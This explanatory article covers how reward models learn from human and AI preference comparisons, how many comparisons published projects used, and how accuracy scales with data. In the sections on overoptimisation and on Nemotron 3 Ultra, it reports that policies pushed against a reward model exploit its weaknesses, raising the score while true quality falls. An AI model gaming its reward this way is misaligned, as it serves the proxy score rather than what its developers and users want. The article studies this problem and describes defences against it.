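# Preference data for reward models: how many comparisons are needed and who should label them

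## What does a reward model learn from comparisons?

A reward model gives an AI system's response a single score. Developers use one to train a language model towards a quality that nobody can write down as a formula, such as the faithfulness of a summary or the helpfulness of an answer. The reward model is trained on thousands of comparisons, in each of which a labeller reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better. From these it learns to predict the choice for new pairs. Developers then train the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though AI systems now supply some of the feedback.

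Labellers compare responses because comparing is easier than writing. People can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write the good one themselves. Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response only has to be better than the other one. The model can still learn something from the label when both responses are wrong.

### One comparison, from prompt to training step

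*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) prints a Reddit post together with summaries of it by different models. The poster has his first ever date tomorrow, is nervous, and would like tips. He and his date will cycle to the beach. Summary A mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Summary B mentions that it is his first date, that they will cycle, and that he is nervous and excited. If a labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks B, then the post, the two summaries and the letter B make up one comparison.

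Both responses often come from the same model. A language model chooses each word at random, weighted by probability, so developers can get two different responses by running the same prompt twice.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer swapped. The old layer chose the next word, and the new one puts out a single number. The developers run it once on the post with summary A and once on the post with summary B, which gives two scores, r(A) and r(B). To turn scores into a prediction they use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

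P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

The pairwise logistic loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to the other)

If r(B) is 1 point higher than r(A), the formula predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers B. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks B and 1.31 if the labeller picks A. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, which widens the gap between the scores if the labeller picked B and narrows it if the labeller picked A.

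The size of each nudge is proportional to the probability the model had given to the other outcome, which is 0.27 when the label agrees with the model and 0.73 when it does not. One contrary label therefore moves the gap almost three times as far as one confirming label. If 73 of 100 labellers would choose B and 27 would choose A, the nudges cancel and the gap stays at 1. So the difference between two scores settles at the log odds of the vote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the difference this way in its account of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A reward model learns how its labellers would vote, but since many training comparisons carry only one label, it has to estimate the likely split from other, similar pairs.

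A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Both OpenAI teams shifted their scores so that human-written responses averaged 0. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the labels don't show whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another.

The score also reflects whatever influenced the labellers, whether or not the developers wanted it to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asked two models who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. It was more up to date, but also longer and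 more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these mattered. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model overvalued length. They had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Comparisons are often extracted from rankings, so the reported size of a dataset can overstate how many independent judgements went into it. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, which overlap heavily. When the team shuffled these comparisons into the data as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

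### Accuracy, agreement and the ceiling

Developers test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these in which the model scores the preferred response higher; guessing gets 50%. Accuracy is easier to interpret alongside the agreement rate, the share of comparisons in which two labellers choose the same response. On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues reached 66.5% accuracy, close to the agreement rate of 66.9%. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and its reward models were 72.4% accurate on comparisons from the labellers who supplied their training data and 69.6% accurate on comparisons from other labellers.

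An agreement rate flatters labellers, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, as it is when both labellers pick each side equally often, InstructGPT's 72.6% becomes a kappa of 0.45. The correction matters most when labels are lopsided. Two labellers who each pick the first response 90% of the time, without reading anything, will agree on 82% of comparisons and have a kappa of 0.

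Disagreement also limits what a reward model can score on the test. If there is a right answer and two labellers differ, one of them is wrong, and a perfect reward model loses a point whenever the test contains the wrong label. A rough estimate of this limit assumes that each labeller is right with probability a and that their mistakes are independent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 72.6% gives a of about 84%, which is the most that a perfect reward model could be expected to score against single labels. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, applies the same reasoning to three possible verdicts and also gets a ceiling of about 84%, from an agreement rate of 71.7%.

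On this reckoning, a reward model could score higher than the agreement rate, which people often mistake for the ceiling. A model that matches the agreement rate does only as well as one labeller, who also makes errors.

The calculation assumes that every comparison is equally hard and has a right answer, but neither assumption holds for matters of taste. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs, and 46.6% of the pairs split the panel three to two. A model that was right on every other pair and guessed at random on the split ones would score 76.7%, while a designer picked at random sides with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues advise treating any accuracy above 78% on their data as suspect, because the most likely explanation is that test answers leaked into training. An accuracy of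 75% could thus be mediocre on one dataset and close to the limit on another, so interpreting it requires knowing how often the labelers agree.

Developers want to know more about a reward model than its accuracy, even when the accuracy figure is trustworthy. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since it stands in for the usefulness of the reward model, which stands in for what people want.

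### Putting the score to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This requires no further training, but each answer takes N times as much compute to produce.

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model only during training. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over many thousands of prompts, these adjustments change the policy substantially.

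KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) measures that distance. Take a response that the trained policy writes, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the original one, take the logarithm, and average over many responses. The unit is the nat. At 0 nats the two policies are identical; at 1 nat the trained policy's responses are, in a typical case, about 2.7 times as likely as they used to be. For best-of-N there is a standard formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also use:

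KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Picking the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives only 10. Reinforcement learning reaches much higher values. Gao and colleagues found that it needed many more nats than best-of-N for a similar gain, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

Distance matters because the reward model is reliable only near the responses it learned from. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the same early reward model, optimising each more strongly than the last, and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation people's ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its rankings ran opposite to theirs. This is called overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*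 (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines as the regime in which the reward-model score rises while the true reward falls.

Plotting the true reward takes more human labels than most teams can afford, so researchers often simulate it. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold reward model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its comparison labels and could check the "true" score of any response at any point.

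Selection explains part of the problem. If each score is the true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, and only half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind could never make true quality fall, yet it did fall in their experiments. Some of the errors must therefore be of a more harmful kind, and they probably occur on responses unlike any in the comparisons, where no label ever corrected the score.

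The usual defence against overoptimisation is a KL penalty. During training, developers subtract from each score an amount that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty for this purpose. More comparisons also help, because they keep the score reliable as the policy drifts further.

### Who supplies the labels

A crowd worker is a paid labeller who doesn't need specialist knowledge. The roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT were crowd workers in this sense, although they had to pass a screening test. A domain expert has training or experience in the subject of the prompt. The designers in *TASTE*, for example, had four to ten years of professional experience and earned about $90 an hour. To get an AI label, developers give a language model, called an LLM judge, the prompt, both responses and written instructions, and it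 returns a verdict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists task verifiers, which are programs that work only where an answer can be checked automatically.

Whether teams use human labels depends largely on cost. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000 and notes that many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead.

The number of comparisons needed depends on who labels them. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each labeller a reliability, β, and multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores by it. With a difference of 1, a labeller with a β of 1 picks the better response 73% of the time, and one with a β of 2 picks it 88% of the time. When two responses are close in quality, the information in a label grows with the square of β, so one label from the more reliable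 labeller is as informative as four from the other. The more reliable labeller is therefore better value at three times the price per label, but worse at five times. Four labels can also cover four different prompts instead of one, which somewhat favours the less reliable labeller. Because the two choices are linked, Liu and colleagues treat selecting comparisons and selecting labellers as one problem.

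That arithmetic covers only careless or uncertain labelling, where mistakes fall on either side. Such label noise shrinks the gaps between scores but leaves their order intact as long as most labels are right, and more data will average it out. But if every labeller favours longer answers, the reward model will learn that bias too, and collecting ten times as many labels from the same source will only reinforce it. Forty contractors have different biases that partly cancel, while a single LLM judge that labels a whole dataset repeats the same biases in every comparison.

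## How many comparisons have real projects used?

Published projects have trained reward models on anywhere from a few hundred comparisons to tens of millions. The range is this wide partly because some teams count prompts, others count pairs of responses, and others count individual judgements. The same dataset can look ten times larger in one unit than in another.

### Prompts, comparisons and annotations

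Ouyang and colleagues give the size of InstructGPT's training set as 33,207 prompts, each with its ranking of four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains

K(K − 1)/2

pairs. That makes 6 comparisons when K is 4 and 36 when K is 9, so the same data amount to at least 199,000 comparisons and at most 1.2 million. The team says only that the pairs outnumbered the prompts by an order of magnitude, which suggests something like 330,000.

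The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses overlap, because a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, and log₂ 362,880 is about 18.5, so a full ranking holds at most as much information as 18 or 19 separate yes-or-no answers. All 36 comparisons also come from one person reading one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues therefore put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step and averaged them, so that a prompt with nine responses had no more weight than a prompt with four.

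Ranking several responses to the same prompt saves labour because the labeller reads the prompt only once. For Llama 2, its 2023 family of open language models, Meta instead had labellers compare just two responses per prompt. *Llama 2* (2023) says the main reason was to get the widest possible variety of prompts.

The size of UltraFeedback, a public dataset common in academic work, depends even more on the unit counted. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes it as 63,967 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 rated on four aspects of quality. That is about 256,000 responses and just over a million ratings. Pairing all the responses to each prompt with one another would give up to 384,000 comparisons. The usual recipe, which Lambert describes in *Preference Data*, pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt with one random lower-rated response, giving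 about 64,000 comparisons.

A dataset can also have a respectable number of comparisons but very few prompts, which limits the range of situations a reward model can learn from. MT-Bench is a test set for chatbots, and the version in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) has 2,396 comparisons by human judges. They cover only 160 contexts, because nearly every pairing of six models appears for each context.

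An annotation is one person's judgement of one comparison, and careful projects buy several per comparison. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA in which three to five annotators labelled each comparison. The team dropped 10% of the comparisons because the labels were too far apart, and another 22% because the labels averaged out to no preference. The full set of a little over 10,000 comparisons took some 30,000 to 50,000 annotations. The team kept 7,118 comparisons, so NVIDIA paid for four to seven annotations for each one it kept.

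Early papers use "comparison" loosely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) calls a labeller's choice of the best of four responses a comparison. That choice shows that one response beat the other three, but not how those three rank. The totals also include repeated questions. The team sent 5% of its questions to five labellers each, so its 60,000 summarisation labels cover roughly 50,000 distinct questions.

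A dataset's reported size can also change when other teams cite it. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons in their summarisation dataset, but Meta lists 176,625. OpenAI released evaluation data alongside the training comparisons, which may explain the difference. Meta lists 13,333 comparisons for WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, while *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives 16,000.

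None of these units measures how many people's preferences a reward model has learned. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowd workers had supplied about 80% of the data when Anthropic reviewed its workforce. On the public website Chatbot Arena, by contrast, visitors vote between two models' answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

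### Five ranges

The table below groups projects into five rough size ranges to make it easier to read. The ranges are not an established classification, and some projects fall between them. The number of comparisons a team used is also weak evidence of how many it needed. Ziegler and colleagues found that people liked a policy trained on 5,000 labels about as much as one trained on 20,000. Shen and colleagues noted that the leading models on a public ranking of reward models had been trained on between 10,000 and more than 700,000 comparisons.

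Researchers have used **hundreds to about 2,000 comparisons** to teach simple behaviour in simulation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots to move with about 700 labels, each a choice between two short video clips. A few hundred comparisons are also enough to test whether the software in a training pipeline works. Language projects rarely use so few, though Böhm and colleagues came close in 2019 when they learned a reward from 2,500 rated news summaries.

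Projects have used **about 5,000 to 20,000 comparisons** for one narrow task or a small, carefully checked general set. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 labels to make a model continue stories in a cheerful tone, and another 5,000 for vivid physical description. HelpSteer2 is also in this range, as are additions to existing datasets. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) started with general preference data and added 19,000 examples from online shopping, on tasks such as rewriting product titles, plus 6,000 examples of ties.

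Most reward models for general assistants with a published count used **about 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons**. Anthropic's 2022 data contain 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs, which it generated by prompting one of its earlier models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also mentions 106,000 safety prompts, but these are not comparisons because each has a single response labeled safe or unsafe. NVIDIA used 82,000 pairs for the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), including data from HelpSteer3, its public set of about 40,000 comparisons.

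Several recent projects used close to 80,000 comparisons because they share data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists two reward models from different developers that both derive from Skywork-Reward, a public collection of 80,000 pairs. The same collection supplies 80,000 of the roughly 420,000 pairs in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025). When its developers trained their larger model, they drew on the Skywork pairs five times as often as on each of the other three sources, so less than a fifth of the pairs supplied more than 60% of the training examples. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), which also draws on Skywork, the team assembled about 109,000 pairs but used only 25,000 comparisons in its two main training stages.

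Some recent sets contain pairs that nobody judged. One example is the preference data for Olmo 3, an open language model with published training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides Olmo 3's preference data into 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, 125,000 pairs labelled by a rule of thumb, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The rule takes one response from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. As the developers acknowledge in *Olmo 3* (2025), the larger model also writes longer answers, so the assumption introduces a length bias. They trained the policy directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

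**A million or more.** Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own for Llama 2. The often-cited figure of 2.9 million also counts public datasets, including more than a million comparisons from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety on different mixtures of the data, and neither used all 2.9 million comparisons. InternLM2-7B-Reward, from 2024, was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs, some labelled by people and some made by AI.

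**Tens of millions.** WorldPM (2025) used about 15 million pairs from public forums, and Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) used 26 million that people and AI models curated together. Nobody has hired people to make this many comparisons for a published reward model. Live voting is also too slow. Chatbot Arena received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in early 2024, and at that rate ten million would take 14 to 27 years. Forum archives already hold years of votes, but those votes reflect readers' own reasons rather than a developer's instructions. Teams often use them for a first stage of training. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about preference data, points out that Anthropic trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using any crowd workers' labels. The 162,000 comparisons in the table exclude that first stage.

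| Project | Year | Count | Unit | Labeller | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hundreds to about 2,000* | | | | | |
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | about 700 | comparisons of video clips | people | simulated robots |
| *About 5,000 to 20,000* | | | | | |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 2019 | 5,000 per task | choices of the best of four | crowd workers | tone of a story |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 7,118 | comparisons, 3–5 annotations each | hired annotators | general assistant |
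| *About 30,000 to 300,000* | | | | | |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | 33,207 | prompts, 6–36 comparisons each | about 40 contractors | general assistant |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | about 40,000 | comparisons | hired annotators | general assistant |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 2019 | 60,000 | choices of the best of four | crowd workers | summarisation |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | comparisons | crowd workers | summarisation |
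| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | 66,000 | comparisons | AI | helpfulness |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | 2024 | 80,000 | comparisons | mixed sources | general assistant |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 2025 | 82,000 | comparisons | mixed sources | general assistant |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | about 162,000 | comparisons, about four per conversation | crowd workers | helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 260,000 | pairs | AI for 125,000, nobody for the rest | training the policy directly |
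| *A million or more* | | | | | |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091 | comparisons | hired annotators | helpfulness and safety |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 2024 | over 2.4 million | comparisons | people and AI | helpfulness and harmlessness |
| *Tens of millions* | | | | | |
| WorldPM | 2025 | about 15 million | comparisons from votes | forum users | general preferences |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 26 million | comparisons | people and AI | general assistant |

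### Why some projects need more

The most obvious reason the counts differ is the breadth of the task. Ziegler and colleagues used the same method and labelling company for style and for summaries, but collected twelve times as many labels for summaries. A cheerful tone is a single quality that looks much the same in every story, while a good summary depends on the original text. An assistant has to summarise, brainstorm, write code and refuse dangerous requests, and labels for one of these tasks may do little to improve a reward model on another. Meta collected separate data for helpfulness and safety because it found that the two can conflict.

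A capable starting model needs fewer comparisons because it has less to learn. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their style tasks needed so few labels because a language model can learn to recognise positive and negative sentiment from a handful of examples. Wang and colleagues used 6,766 comparisons to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions. In October 2024, their best reward model ranked first among more than 140 in a public ranking, although it had also learned from numerical ratings of the same responses.

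However, NVIDIA's team observed that larger policies increasingly found and exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one, so for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) it used both a larger reward model and more training data. Although a better language model makes it easier to learn what labellers want, it also makes it harder to keep the reward score reliable during training.

Longer responses probably also increase the number of comparisons needed, though none of these projects isolated the effect. A labeller gives one verdict per comparison, however long the responses are. Longer responses can differ in more ways that could explain the verdict, and a reward model needs more examples to tell these explanations apart. Responses in OpenAI's summarisation set average 35 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while Meta's average 234 and come at the end of conversations of about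 four turns. Meta has about 22 times as many comparisons as OpenAI's 64,832, but they contain about 47 times as much text, counting each prompt with one response.

The number of collection rounds may matter most for the largest human datasets. For Llama 2, Meta collected labels in weekly batches, using its latest models to write the responses, so that the reward model kept up with the changing policy. Lambert counts 14 stages, which makes the average batch about 100,000 comparisons. Llama 2's million-plus comparisons are therefore more like 14 datasets of ordinary size than a single enormous one. Anthropic's last phase added only 22,000 comparisons over five weeks of roughly weekly updates.

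Collecting new labels during training doesn't always help. When Ziegler and colleagues did this, people preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time to those from a policy trained only on labels of the original model's outputs, but it made no difference on the style tasks. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra reward model now takes written principles as input along with the two responses, so the team can change its goals between rounds without collecting new comparisons or retraining the reward model. The team still gathers new data aimed at the policy's weaknesses.

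### What laboratories disclose in 2026

The leading laboratories have published little about how much preference data they use. The latest counts in the table date from 2022 for OpenAI and Anthropic and from 2023 for Meta. In 2024, Shen and colleagues complained that technical reports stressed the quality of preference data but gave "little to no details" about it. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process and writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The proportion of human to AI labels used to train the latest models is also unknown.

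Some projects still publish exact figures, such as DeepSeek's 66,000 and Nemotron-Cascade's 82,000, but even open developers do so inconsistently. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) names NVIDIA's sources as HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and part of a public release of 140,000 Arena votes. Six months later, NVIDIA said it had scaled up the training data for the Nemotron 3 Ultra reward model, but not by how much. In describing alignment training, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) mentions "newly collected preference data" and again gives no number. Poor record-keeping is unlikely to be the reason, since NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's mathematics data started from exactly 95,164 problems.

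It is also unclear how much companies use votes from their own users. Lambert shows a screenshot of ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two answers, and notes that companies may train on these choices or only use them to evaluate models. If one in a thousand of 200 million daily users voted once, a company would collect 200,000 comparisons in a day, more than Anthropic's crowd workers supplied in the whole 2022 project.

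A published total would also understate how many comparisons a laboratory had bought. Commercial suppliers usually deliver labels in weekly batches, and Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of the early ones, while they are still settling instructions and quality checks. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data is probably never used in a final model.

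## How much accuracy does each doubling of the data buy?

Studies from 2020 and 2022 found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's pairwise accuracy by about one percentage point. Later work found larger gains on some datasets and sometimes no gain on tests that differ from the training data.

### The early curves

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy on held-out comparisons, so the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 added a little over three points. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points and required no new labels.

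Two years later, Bai and colleagues found a roughly log-linear trend, meaning that each doubling adds about the same amount. For their helpfulness comparisons they fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They don't say which logarithm they used. If it is the natural logarithm, which is the usual choice, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.69, or 1.0 point, close to OpenAI's figure. If it is base 10, the gain is less than half a point. With either base, doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the model. OpenAI found the opposite order, so neither study gives a general rule for choosing between a bigger model and more labels.

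The fit also applies to a fairly narrow range of data. Curves for combined helpfulness and harmlessness data were less regular. When Bai and colleagues trained on OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, the behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted. They suspected this was related to the 6-billion-parameter model that had written the summaries.

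For Llama 2, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on all the labels it had collected by each week, and accuracy was still rising when the last data was added. Shen and colleagues say accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million comparisons, but Meta's curves cover only the 1.4 million that it collected itself. Some of the gain may have come from newer data, not just more of it. Meta took test comparisons from every weekly batch, and the later training batches probably resembled the later test comparisons more closely than the earlier batches did.

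Average accuracy can also hide differences between clear and close comparisons. Meta's helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of its helpfulness comparisons when labellers had called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Meta cared most about the clear cases, and a point of average accuracy is worth more if it comes from those than from near-ties, where the labels are close to random.

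### What a doubling costs

At an assumed price of $1 a label, going from 64,000 comparisons to 128,000 costs $64,000 and adds about one point of accuracy, if the trend holds. The next doubling costs $128,000 and the one after that $256,000, each for about the same gain. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 would have cost only $8,000. At 1.1 points per doubling, a team with 64,000 comparisons would need about 1.5 million to gain five more points.

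OpenAI's measurements stopped at 64,000, so even the first of these steps is an extrapolation. The trend also has to flatten eventually, because disagreement among labellers limits how well any model can score.

A team can sometimes get more out of each label instead of buying more labels. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the strength of a preference, which a plain choice doesn't record. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so the method ranks a labeller's comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to give the quicker choices larger differences in score. It compares times only within one labeller's work, because some people are generally slower than others. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data, a saving of 0.3 to 0.7 of a doubling.

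### Some datasets gain more than others

Shen and colleagues tested whether the same rate holds across different datasets. They used four public datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 examples each: Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. On each one they trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. At the largest size they used two versions of Llama 2, the original and the one Meta had already turned into a chat assistant.

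Accuracy rose most on SafeRLHF, by 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling depending on the model, or two to four times OpenAI's figure. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones. The chat version of Llama 2 may have gained less on Anthropic's data because it had already trained on part of it, but the 7-billion-parameter models also gained less on datasets released after Llama 2.

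Shen and colleagues also measured what share of each dataset a model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. Models needed 10% to 25% of Anthropic's data, depending on the model, but at least half of SafeRLHF. They conclude that SafeRLHF contains less redundancy. Its small size doesn't explain the result, because the Chatbot Arena set is about as small.

The 95% threshold makes small samples sound better than they are, because random guessing already gets 50%. If the final accuracy is 70%, then 95% of it is 66.5%, and the remaining 75% to 90% of the data adds the other 3.5 points. Going from a quarter of the dataset to all of it takes two doublings, and going from a tenth takes a little over three, so each doubling adds between 1 and 1.75 points. This is broadly in line with the earlier curves.

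Pairs of similar responses seemed a likely cause of redundancy, since a labeller's choice between two nearly identical answers provides little information. Anthropic's data contain far more such pairs than UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues therefore trained reward models only on pairs with clearly different responses and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The selected pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones. It remains unclear why doubling one dataset improves accuracy several times as much as doubling another.

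Results were less encouraging on RewardBench, an outside benchmark that tests reward models on chat, hard chat, reasoning and safety comparisons from many sources. On most of these tasks, more training data didn't improve performance, and sometimes made it worse. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic's data. SafeRLHF led on safety at every sample size, while Anthropic's data led on reasoning and UltraFeedback on chat. Collecting more of a dataset less suited to the task did not close the gap. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a preference dataset report how much the whole set adds over a random 10% to 25% of it.

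### Why held-out accuracy and outside benchmarks disagree

Held-out comparisons use the same kinds of prompts as the training data, with responses from the same models and judgements from the same labellers under the same instructions. Learning anything that helps predict those labellers' choices, including their quirks, therefore raises held-out accuracy.

If labellers choose the longer response 65% of the time, a reward model that has learned only to prefer length will score 65% on held-out comparisons. The same model will score below 50% on a benchmark whose builders deliberately made the wrong answers longer. As more data reinforces this preference, accuracy can rise on the held-out comparisons while falling on the benchmark.

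*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares data sources while holding dataset size fixed. The researchers trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, using the same frozen language model and fitting only a final layer. They then tested all four on the same UltraFeedback comparisons. They found that a reward model did well only if its training data covered the kinds of comparison in the test and it had learned large enough differences in score between better and worse responses. More data from the same source may add little coverage, which would explain why a larger dataset can fail to help on an outside benchmark.

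More data can help on outside tests when it is varied or well chosen. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes training reward models on two collections, one of 270,000 pairs from many sources, judged by GPT-4o, and the other of the 80,000 Skywork pairs. Using only part of either collection made the models worse, and combining both in full made them better. Pooling data indiscriminately is less useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even a combination of almost all popular public datasets did not beat its curated mixture.

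Accuracy also doesn't always reflect differences between datasets. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy changed little until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the training labels.

### Fifteen million votes

Forum votes allow a test on a much larger scale. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took two random answers to the same forum question and treated the one with the higher net vote as preferred.

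They first compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, even though most of the benchmark isn't about mathematics. At one point per doubling, making up Quora's 15-point deficit would take 15 doublings, which would require more pairs than any forum could supply.

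The team then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, going through the data once. They tracked the pairwise logistic loss on 12 test sets, and the results depended on what each test set measured.

Three of the test sets measure how well reward models detect answers that look good but have factual errors, miss the question or leave something out. Loss on these sets fell as a power law for models of every size, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same percentage.

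Six sets have objective questions, where one answer is demonstrably right. They cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions. More data didn't improve the smallest model on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one programming set and on following instructions, but got worse on harder sets, including a graduate-level science test. Only the 72-billion-parameter model, which was large enough to judge the answers, improved on all six.

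The remaining three sets record the subjective preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors, NVIDIA's trained annotators and GPT-4. Loss on these sets levelled off early or rose as the data grew, with no downward trend at any model size.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that style is part of the reason. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one, because it favoured length more strongly than the voters did. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, but as the model came to rely less on length, accuracy on the second rose slowly with the logarithm of the data. If the people or AI systems that labelled a test set like long, heavily formatted answers, a reward model that has stopped rewarding length will score lower on it even as its judgement of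 content improves.

To check this, the team adjusted the test results for length and for the number of lists, headings and bold passages. The adjustment changed the results on the Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the effect was larger for bigger models and after more training, which fits the explanation. But it made almost no difference on NVIDIA's labels, where results also didn't improve with more data, so style can't be the whole explanation. The team calls the missing trend an open question and suspects that forum voters and test labellers disagree about more than style.

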